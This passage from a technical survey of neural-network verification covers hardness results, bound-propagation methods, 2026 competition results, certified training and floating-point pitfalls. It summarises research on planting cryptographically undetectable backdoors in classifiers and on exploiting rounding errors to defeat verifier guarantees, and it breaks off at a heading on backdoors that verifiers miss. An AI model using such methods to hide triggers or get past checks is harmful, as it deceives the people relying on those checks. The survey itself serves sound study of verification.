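$$z = h - s, \qquad 0 \le h \le M(1 - t), \qquad 0 \le s \le Mt.$$

If $t = 0$, then $s = 0$ and the unit is active. If $t = 1$, then $h = 0$ and it is inactive. The constant $M$ must be at least as large as the maximum of $|z|$, so the encoding works only if we can bound the input of every unit. The result is a mixed-integer linear program. General-purpose solvers exist for these programs, but deciding whether one has a solution is also NP-complete.

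### Approximating the nearest adversarial example

Even approximating the distance to the nearest adversarial example, for instance to within a factor of two, is hard in the worst case. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of $0.99 \ln n$ of the smallest perturbation for a ReLU network with $n$ units, unless P = NP (that is, unless NP-complete problems have efficient algorithms). They measured a perturbation by the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs, known as the $\ell_1$ norm.

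For $n = 10{,}000$, this factor is about 9. The theorem describes how the factor grows with the size of the network, so it doesn't imply that any particular network of 10,000 units is hard. It also covers only one norm and, like the results above, only the worst case.

But the theorem does limit how close the bounds from fast attacks and fast verifiers can be. An attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, and a robustness proof gives a lower bound. If a fast attack and a fast verifier always produced bounds within a factor of $0.99 \ln n$ of each other, together they would form the kind of approximation algorithm that Weng and colleagues ruled out. So for any fast attack and verifier, the bounds must differ by more than this factor on some networks.

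### Other kinds of network

Smooth activation functions, sequences of unlimited length and richer specifications can make the problem harder than NP-complete. For some networks, no algorithm can solve it in general. The table does not account for rounding errors except in quantised networks, which store numbers in a short fixed format, such as 8 bits.

| Network and property | Can an algorithm always decide it? | Cost in the worst case |
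|---|---|---|
| Linear network, search for a counterexample | Yes | Polynomial |
| ReLU network, search for a counterexample | Yes | NP-complete |
| ReLU network, properties that mix "for every" and "there is" | Yes | At most doubly exponential |
| Quantised network, search for a counterexample | Yes | NP-complete for ordinary number formats |
| Sigmoid or tanh network, general properties | Unknown | Unknown |
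| Recurrent ReLU network, sequences of any length | No | – |
| Transformers in general, sequences of any length | No | – |

The third row covers properties such as "for every output, there is an input that produces it". Bollig translates these into statements of linear arithmetic over the real numbers, for which decision procedures exist. These procedures take doubly exponential time, which grows like $2^{2^n}$, so decidability is little help in practice.

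A quantised network has finitely many inputs, so trying them all would always give an answer. Searching for a counterexample is in NP because every input is short and can be checked by running the network once. It is also NP-hard, since the translation from logic needs only multiples of ½ and a number format large enough to count the clauses. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić, 2021) proves a stronger result for properties written in a logic that can describe extremely long numbers in a few symbols. The problem is then at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

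Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, $e^z/(1 + e^z)$, use exponentials. Bollig presents a proof by Omri Isac and colleagues that verifying general properties of networks with sigmoid, tanh and two ReLU-like functions is equivalent to deciding the truth of all statements about real numbers that use addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked whether any algorithm can do this, and the question is still open. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in the 1990s that one exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, is true.

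This uncertainty matters less if we can tolerate a small error. Suppose we want to know whether a score can exceed 5 on a bounded set of inputs, and we know a Lipschitz constant for the network. Computing the score on a fine enough grid gives its maximum to within 0.001, which answers the question unless the maximum is within 0.001 of 5. This shows that the approximate problem is decidable, but the method is impractical because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

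A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step, the same layer receives the new item and its own previous output, called the hidden state. Bollig proves that no algorithm can always decide whether some sequence makes the output of such a network reach ½. The proof relies on storing a string of any length in a single real number. A unit that holds $p$ and reads a bit $u$ can replace $p$ with $(p + u)/2$. Starting from 0 and reading 1, 1 and 0, it holds 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.375. In binary, 0.375 is 0.011, whose digits after the point are the bits read, in reverse order.

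With two such numbers, a network can compare two strings that grow as it reads, which is enough to express Post's correspondence problem. This problem asks whether we can choose pairs of strings from a list, in any order and with repetition, so that joining the first strings gives the same text as joining the second strings. No algorithm solves it for every list. Limiting the length of the input sequence removes this obstacle, because we can then write out each step as a separate layer of an ordinary feed-forward network. For ReLU networks, the search for a counterexample is then in NP again.

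Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can simulate any computer program if they have unlimited precision and steps. Some questions about them are therefore undecidable, and Bollig writes that general results on which kinds are decidable have yet to be explored. Limiting the length of the text should again make the problem easier, though perhaps not easy enough. Transformers multiply computed values together and usually apply softmax, so exact verification raises Tarski's question about exponentials. Replacing softmax with a rule that selects the largest value leaves only ordinary arithmetic with multiplication, which Tarski proved decidable.

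### Networks built to hide a backdoor

NP-hardness implies that an efficient algorithm must fail on some networks, but it gives no method for finding them. Cryptography can be used to construct hard cases deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues considered a client who pays a dishonest contractor to train a classifier. The contractor builds in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input.

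In one of their constructions, the classifier checks whether an input contains a valid digital signature and changes its answer if it does. Inputs with valid signatures exist, but if the signature scheme is secure, nobody can produce one efficiently without the key. The client could therefore test the classifier on any inputs they could find without noticing a difference from a classifier without this check.

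Someone who reads the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures. But for one training method based on random features, Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that even a client who sees the weights and the training data cannot detect. Their undetectability depends on the assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, which some modern encryption also requires.

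Suppose the honest classifier is robust around most inputs, while the tampered one has an adversarial example near every input. An efficient, sound verifier that could prove the honest classifier robust would distinguish the two, because it could never prove the tampered one robust. If the assumption holds, no such verifier exists, so the client cannot efficiently confirm even a true claim of robustness. The result applies to specific constructions and does not show that ordinary training produces networks this hard to verify.

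### How hard trained networks are

None of these theorems shows that a typical trained network is hard to verify. Solving logical formulas is just as hard in the worst case, yet programs routinely solve large formulas from engineering problems. Trained networks might also be easier to verify than the worst case, since training is not designed to encode difficult puzzles.

The total number of activation patterns is a poor guide to how long a proof takes. The best evidence for this is the size of the networks that verifiers can handle. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading tools can verify robustness for networks with more than a million neurons, although going beyond a few million remains a challenge. A million undecided ReLUs would have about $10^{301{,}030}$ conceivable patterns, and the tools cannot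 be examining anything close to that number.

However, the size of the largest network verified is weak evidence of how often verifiers succeed. The same tool may prove one image robust in seconds and run out of time on the next, or succeed at a small ε and fail at a larger one. Measuring how the number of necessary splits grows with network size, for a fixed kind of property, would give better evidence. A theorem about typical cases would need a precise description of what trained networks have in common, and nobody has a generally accepted one.

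The number of undecided ReLUs probably explains much of the variation. Suppose a unit in the first layer receives 0.8 for the original image, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 5. At ε = 0.1, its input stays between 0.3 and 1.3, so it is always active and needs no split. At ε = 0.2, its input can range from −0.2 to 1.8, and the verifier may have to check both the active and inactive cases. In deeper layers, the exact range of a unit's input is hard to compute, so a verifier has to estimate it. A loose estimate can leave a unit undecided even if it never switches.

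## Approximate bounds and what verifiers prove in practice

A loose estimate can defeat a proof even in a network with two ReLUs. Take

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad -1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1,$$

and suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 2.5. The property is true, because the largest value $y$ can reach is 2. But the two standard fast methods put the maximum at 4 and at 3, so neither proves the property.

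### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic records the lowest and highest value each number could take. Here $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ both lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, each lies between 0 and 2, so their sum lies between 0 and 4. The method is sound because no step leaves out a possible value, but it is loose because it ignores that $z_1$ and $z_2$ depend on the same inputs. They cannot both equal 2, since $z_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ and $z_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$.

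For a whole layer $Wh + b$, with every entry of $h$ between the corresponding entries of $l$ and $u$, the new bounds are

$$l' = W^+ l + W^- u + b, \qquad u' = W^+ u + W^- l + b,$$

where $W^+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones. The calculation costs about as much as running the network a few times.

The looseness builds up from layer to layer. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split a verifier's work between two GPUs and used interval arithmetic for some hidden layers to reduce communication. They tested this on MNIST networks with layers of 256 units at ε = 0.02. The lower bounds on the scores were unchanged, apart from rounding, in the shallowest network, which needed no interval bounds between layers. They were off by up to 5.6 in a network with twice as many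 layers and by up to 792 in one with three times as many. An error of 792 makes a bound useless if the correct class leads by only a few points.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation describes each unit by formulas in the inputs instead of by two numbers. Suppose a ReLU receives $z$ between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, and returns $h$. The points $(z, h)$ then lie inside a triangle:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

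For $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, the last condition becomes $h \le z/2 + 1$. Applying it to both ReLUs gives

$$y \le \left(\frac{z_1}{2} + 1\right) + \left(\frac{z_2}{2} + 1\right) = 2 + x_1 \le 3.$$

The input $x_2$ has cancelled out, which could not happen in interval arithmetic.

CROWN, the most widely used method of this kind, extends the calculation to deep networks by working backwards from the output. At each stage, the bound on $y$ is a weighted sum of one layer's units. To get an upper bound on $y$, CROWN replaces every unit with a positive weight by that unit's upper line and every unit with a negative weight by a lower line. The result is a weighted sum of the units one layer earlier. When only the inputs remain, CROWN sets each to whichever end of its range makes the sum largest. The lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so CROWN must first estimate the range of every hidden unit.

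The upper line is fixed, but $h \ge \alpha z$ is a valid lower bound for any α between 0 and 1. The choice of α affects the lower bound on $y$. With α = 1 for both ReLUs, we get $y \ge 2x_1 \ge -2$. With α = 0, we get $y \ge 0$, which is exact. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, separately for each unit. Adjusting them doesn't improve the upper bound of 3, which uses only the upper lines.

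Some verifiers use zonotopes instead. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as all the points reachable from a centre by moving along fixed directions, each by any multiple between −1 and 1. A zonotope also keeps track of shared inputs. In the example, the usual zonotope rule places each $h$ between $z/2$ and $z/2 + 1$, so $y$ lies between $x_1$ and $x_1 + 2$, and therefore between −1 and 3 overall.

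### The convex relaxation barrier

No algorithm that encloses each ReLU in its own triangle can lower the bound below 3. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, both ReLUs receive 1 and return 1, but the triangles also allow each to return 1.5.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Hadi Salman and colleagues computed the best bounds any method can reach if it relaxes each ReLU separately. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 image classifiers, some with ordinary training and some with robust training, and the calculations took more than 22 years of processor time. The optimal bounds were only slightly better than those of fast verifiers, and most of the gap between what verifiers could prove and the errors that PGD attacks found remained. Some of that gap might exist because the attacks missed closer errors, but the result meant that researchers had little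 to gain from solving the same relaxation more exactly.

One way past the barrier is to relax several ReLUs together, as Gagandeep Singh and colleagues (2019) did in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. In the example, $z_1$ and $z_2$ cannot both be large, because $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$ for all permitted inputs. Over this smaller region, the two outputs satisfy

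$$h_1 + h_2 \le 1 + \frac{z_1 + z_2}{2} = 1 + x_1 \le 2.$$

This single extra inequality gives the true maximum and proves the property. For larger groups of ReLUs, the number of inequalities needed to describe all possible combinations grows very quickly, so verifiers can use only some of them. The verifier α,β-CROWN adds such inequalities, called cutting planes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that one of its methods, BICCOS, derives them from the cases the verifier has already considered.

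### Branch and bound

The other way past the barrier is to split the problem into cases. The four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs give four formulas for $y$: $2x_1$, $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ and 0. None exceeds 2 on the permitted inputs, so checking the four cases proves the property without approximation.

A larger network can have exponentially many cases, and branch and bound is designed to avoid checking most of them. It computes a fast bound for the whole problem and splits the problem in two at a ReLU only if that bound is too loose. It then does the same for each half.

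| Case | Bound on $y$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ReLU fixed | $2 + x_1 \le 3$ | Too loose: split the first ReLU |
| First inactive | $1 + (x_1 - x_2)/2 \le 2$ | Proved |
| First active | $1 + (3x_1 + x_2)/2 \le 3$ | Too loose: split the second ReLU |
| First active, second inactive | $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$ | Proved |
| Both active | $2x_1 \le 2$ | Proved |

Three final cases were enough because the case with the first ReLU inactive needed no further split. The reduction is tiny here, but in a network with 300 undecided ReLUs, if the bound settles a case after 20 splits, the verifier need not check the $2^{280}$ activation patterns within it. A split may also do little to tighten the bound, as in the case with the first ReLU active, where the bound stayed at 3. If this keeps happening, the number of cases doubles with each further level of splitting.

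Each split also restricts the inputs, and a bound that ignores the restriction can be too loose. Suppose we want the largest value of $x_1$ when both ReLUs are inactive. The original limits allow 1. But now neither $x_1 + x_2$ nor $x_1 - x_2$ can be positive, so subtracting half of each can only raise the expression:

$$x_1 \le x_1 - \tfrac12 (x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2) = 0.$$

The β in α,β-CROWN refers to the multipliers of ½. The verifier adjusts them and the slopes α by gradient methods, so it does not need to solve a separate linear program for each case. A GPU can then bound thousands of cases at once.

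A verifier can split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. If we cut the range of $x_2$ into four equal strips, even interval arithmetic gives a bound of 2.5 in each strip and proves the property. This works well for networks with five inputs, such as those used for collision avoidance, but halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would produce $2^{784}$ boxes.

Researchers have also tried to reuse work between proofs. If a verifier has shown that every activation vector in a box at a hidden layer leads to the right class, any later problem whose activation vectors all fall inside that box needs no further work. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that the benefit varied widely with the training method and the dataset. A box that covers many problems leaves undecided every ReLU that is undecided in any of them, so it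 may be too loose to prove anything. Their improved method was on average 1.13 times as fast as the previous way of reusing proofs.

### The 2026 competition

The yearly verification contest gives the broadest comparison of these methods. Tools are scored on their correct and wrong answers. To weight the benchmarks equally, Ladner and colleagues divided each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points, so each benchmark was worth up to 100. They ran all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The time limits were short, for example 20 seconds per problem for a set of sentence classifiers and 116 seconds for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

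Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total.

| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Proved | Refuted | Wrong or invalid answers | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |
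| SuperSimple (ninth place) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 |

α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds, branch and bound and cutting planes on a GPU. PyRAT relies on several kinds of zonotope. NeuralSAT borrows from programs that solve logical formulas: when it finds that a combination of ReLU states is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it. Vibecheck, a newcomer from Stony Brook University, uses most of these techniques. Its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months, and it gave no wrong answers in the main track.

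SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered as a baseline. It runs a PGD attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Some of the difference comes from weaker hardware and from benchmarks on which it solved nothing. Still, as one would expect, a simple attack finds most of the errors that the best tools can find, while most proofs require more than a single relaxation.

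α,β-CROWN solved 94% of all the problems. This figure flatters it slightly, since almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases), and it solved all of those. On the other benchmarks it solved 91%. The table below gives its results on a selection.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
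| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 64% | 17% | 20% |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 70% | 19% | 12% |
| Networks trained to be provable | – | 60 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% | 0% | 39% |
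| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These shares depend on how the problems were chosen. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed images on which plain CROWN could prove the network robust. For the vision transformers, they removed such images and also those for which a strong attack found an error. A random sample of images would contain more easy cases.

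The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. In some of these, an attacker can change only one pixel, but in others the attacker can change all 150,528 input values. A benchmark of image generators has networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of its 21 problems. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks, whose units mostly take only the values 1 and −1.

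Difficulty does not depend on the function alone, as another benchmark, ReluSplitter, shows. It includes networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems in this benchmark, with extra time for the rewritten networks, while PyRAT solved 94. The organisers also included 100 logical formulas encoded as networks, like those in the proofs of NP-hardness. Four tools solved all of them, but the formulas have at most 100 variables.

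### Checking the verifiers' claims

The contest does not yet require a checkable proof when a tool reports that a property holds, so the organisers can detect a false report only if another tool finds a counterexample. This matters for the vision transformer benchmark, where ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, for 123. ACT's results may be correct, but the benchmark's proposers warn that it contains little that could expose an unsound verifier, because they removed the images with known errors. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks.

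*SoundnessBench* addresses this problem with networks built to contain counterexamples that ordinary attacks have trouble finding. On its 60 problems in 2026, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers, α,β-CROWN gave one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none.

The 2025 contest results raise a similar doubt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool NNV claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 problems received both verdicts. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which might explain the conflict. In 2026, NNV claimed 93 proofs on this benchmark.

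α,β-CROWN solved 129 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems in 2025 and 160 in 2026. It had already solved all the ACAS Xu, sentence-classifier and malware problems in 2025, and its result on the fully connected image classifiers went from 153 to 152 out of 180. The counts of proofs and refutations suggest that the organisers drew new CIFAR-100 problems for 2026, which may explain some of the improvement. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, which solved 112 of the CIFAR-100 problems in 2025 and 137 in 2026. If that listing is accurate, the 2026 set was probably easier, and α,β-CROWN's gain of 31 problems overstates its improvement.

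### Training networks to be provable

An alternative to improving verifiers is to train a network so that loose bounds are good enough. The simplest method uses interval bound propagation (IBP) to compute lower and upper bounds on each class's score over all perturbations of a training image up to ε. It then trains the network to classify the image correctly even if the correct class gets its lowest possible score within these bounds and every other class gets its highest. When this succeeds, the interval bounds prove robustness.

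Such training favours small weights and ReLUs that stay either active or inactive. For example, the first-layer unit from earlier, which receives 0.8 for the original image, was undecided at ε = 0.2 because the absolute values of its weights added up to 5. If training reduces that sum to 3, the unit's input stays between 0.2 and 1.4, so its ReLU is always active.

But this training also penalises errors that exist only because the bounds are loose. Das and colleagues describe two newer methods intended to reduce this penalty. SABR computes bounds on small, carefully chosen parts of the permitted region, and TAPS combines interval bounds with PGD attacks. Their estimates of the worst case can be too optimistic, but later proofs are still sound because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

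Ladner and colleagues report results for six convolutional networks trained with another method, MTL-IBP, which mixes the loss on attacked images with the loss from interval bounds. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. All values of ε are for the max norm.

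| Data and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

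At 2/255, the wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but the comparison is inconclusive because some images timed out. If all of those images were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

These networks are much less accurate on ordinary images. They score about 84% on CIFAR-10 when trained for ε = 2/255 and 57% for 8/255, while a network that Ilyas and colleagues trained without regard to robustness scored 95%. The networks also differ in design, so training is not the only cause of the gap.

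### Certified and empirical robust accuracy

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks available. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reported about 74% for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with very large-scale adversarial training. The best certified accuracy in the table for the same dataset, norm and ε is 35.5%.

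The two figures behind this 38-point difference come from different networks, so the difference does not measure robustness that exists but has not been proved. For a single network, the gap between the two measures consists of images on which the attack found no error and the verifier found no proof. For the standard network at 8/255, the verifier left only 1.3% of images unresolved, so even a perfect verifier could not raise the network's certified accuracy above 36.8%. The network misclassifies most images under the worst permitted perturbation, and its accuracy on unaltered images, 57%, is lower than the other network's accuracy under attack.

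Most of the difference therefore comes from training networks to be provably robust and keeping them small enough for current verifiers. Nobody knows how much of the 74% a complete proof would confirm. Standard attacks are much stronger than those of 2014, but earlier defences also looked robust until someone designed a better attack.

The comparison is harder for ImageNet. Chang Liu, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues (2023) reported an empirical robust accuracy of about 60% at 4/255 in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. The closest certified result in the table is 28% at only 1/255 for TinyImageNet, which has smaller images and 200 classes instead of 1,000.

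### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides guarantees for large networks without analysing their layers. It builds a new classifier $g$ from an existing one, $f$: for an image $x$, $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often when we add random noise to $x$. Suppose each pixel receives independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and $f$ returns the most common class with probability $p > \frac12$. Then $g$ returns the same class for every image within a Euclidean distance of

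$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability $p$. For σ = 0.5 and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$.

The formula assumes the worst possible arrangement of errors. If the noisy images fall in the correct class with probability $p$, this probability cannot drop to ½ at any point closer than $R$, and it can drop to ½ at distance $R$ only if the boundary is flat. The calculation uses no property of $f$ other than $p$, so $f$ can be a network of any size.

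We can only estimate $p$ by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and each guarantee takes many runs. If the network assigns the same class to all of 100,000 noisy copies, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 copies can give at that confidence, and adding more copies raises it very slowly. A larger radius therefore requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

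Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019) measured this trade-off on ImageNet in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. With σ = 0.25, their smoothed classifier had 67% ordinary accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, ordinary accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at radius 2 was 19%. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71% by using a pretrained image generator to remove the noise before classification.

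These percentages are much higher than those for the max norm, but a Euclidean radius of 0.5 is small for an ImageNet picture. If all 150,528 input values change by the same amount, that amount can be at most $0.5/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0013$, or a third of one 8-bit brightness step. A max-norm perturbation of 4/255 can have a Euclidean length of up to 6.1. The 71% figure therefore doesn't contradict the lower max-norm figures and can't replace them.

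### Size limits and transformers

VGG16, with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the 2026 contest. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, some 7,000 times as many. As the competition results show, parameter counts are a poor guide to how hard a proof is, but they do determine how much memory a verifier needs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units. Its weights take up 4 gigabytes, and running CROWN on a small network built around it used nearly 27 gigabytes of memory.

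In tests on wide networks, splitting the stored weights across two GPUs reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds. But once branch and bound starts, the adjustable slopes α take up more memory than the weights, so adding GPUs to hold the weights will not be enough on its own to verify much larger networks.

Besides coping with a transformer's size, a verifier must bound the multiplications and softmax in its attention layers. The vision transformers in the contest have two or three layers, each with three attention heads (parallel units that decide which parts of the input to combine). Their designers also replaced one standard component with another that is easier to bound. Even at ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved. The networks classify only 60% to 62% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

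For language models, researchers have so far proved narrower statements. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and in the second layer of a larger version. The bounds hold only for small neighbourhoods around a few sample texts, and they describe what individual attention heads do, not what the model writes. CROWN gave better results than interval arithmetic on small models but worse results on GPT-2, so the ranking of methods on small networks may not carry over to large ones. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also applies a verifier to language models, using zonotopes from the tool CORA, and says that verifiers usually have to give up completeness to handle large networks.

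Language models are also hard to verify because their inputs are sequences of tokens, and no token lies halfway between two others. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that only runs the model, without using its internals, must in the worst case test every permitted text. A verifier that uses the model's internals can instead bound its behaviour on a continuous region around the vectors that represent the tokens. But most points in such a region correspond to no text, and the region may exclude harmless changes of wording.

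In the sentence-classifier benchmark, each sentence is rewritten in ways meant to preserve its meaning, for example with spelling changes or paraphrases. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns the sentence and its variants into vectors, and the smallest box around those vectors in a 30-dimensional space is the region to verify. The verifier must prove that a classifier with 128 hidden units gives every point in the box the same class. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs cover the classifier but not Sentence-BERT, so a paraphrase that nobody generated may produce a vector outside the box.

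## Proofs over real numbers and networks run in floating point

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers. A computer running the network stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of nearly every addition and multiplication. The program therefore computes a slightly different function from the one the verifier analyses, and a property proved for the real-number function can fail for the program.

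### Rounding and the order of addition

The usual format is 32-bit floating point, which gives each number a sign, 24 significant binary digits (about seven decimal digits) and an exponent that sets its scale. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so adding 1 to $10^8$ gives $10^8$ again. Hence

$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0, \qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1.$$

Both expressions equal 1 over the real numbers, where the grouping of additions doesn't affect the result. Floating-point addition lacks this property, called associativity. The result also depends on the precision, since both groupings give 1 in the 64-bit format, which keeps 53 binary digits.

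Ten numbers can be added two at a time in 34,459,425 ways, and different software and hardware use different ones. *TAO* (2025) lists the grouping of operations and the scheduling of parallel work among the reasons deployed networks do not always give reproducible results. Manino and colleagues point out that the ONNX format does not have to specify the order either. The file a verifier reads may therefore not determine exactly which function a computer will run.

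Rounding can break even simple properties. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, $x/(1 + |x|)$, an activation function that in exact arithmetic never decreases as $x$ grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 for $x = 15$ but 0.93749994 for $x = 15.00000286$. The denominator should be 16.00000286 but rounds up to about 16.0000038, which makes the result too small.

### Failures in ordinary networks

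Rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the gap between the top two class scores, so they can change the predicted class only when those scores nearly tie. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such near-ties in small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they had trained to be robust, not to mislead a verifier. They used MIPVerify, which is complete in principle but turns each verification problem into a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to a solver that calculates in floating point.

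Jia and Rinard took test images that MIPVerify had declared robust and darkened each one until it was only just robust, aiming to get within $10^{-7}$ of the brightness at which the verifier would report a counterexample. They then used the verifier to find the image within ε of the darkened one where the correct class had the smallest lead, and made random changes of up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per pixel, hoping that rounding would cause a misclassification. The final image still had to lie within ε of the darkened one.

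They tested 32 images from each dataset on five convolution implementations available in the software library PyTorch. The table shows how often they found an image that the network misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled out misclassification.

| How the network computed convolutions | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
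| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd's algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd's algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of them.

These violations of the guarantee are real but very narrow. Darkening an image by another $10^{-7}$ moves no pixel by more than $10^{-7}$, so if MIPVerify was right that the darker image had a counterexample within ε, the original darkened image had one within $\varepsilon + 10^{-7}$. An MNIST image wrongly proved robust at ε = 0.1 would then have a counterexample within 0.1000001 anyway. The 26% success rate is also weak evidence of how often proofs fail for ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard chose the brightness to make failure as likely as possible.

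Looser bounds give a verifier some accidental protection against rounding errors. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove robustness so close to the limit. To mislead CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to build a special network. One class has a constant score of $10^{-7}$, and the other's score comes from a ReLU whose largest input over the permitted images is exactly 0. In real arithmetic that ReLU always returns 0, so the first class wins. Rounding can lift the ReLU's output above $10^{-7}$, and did in all five implementations. Multiplying both scores by $10^7$ would bring them to an ordinary size.

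### A backdoor that the verifier misses

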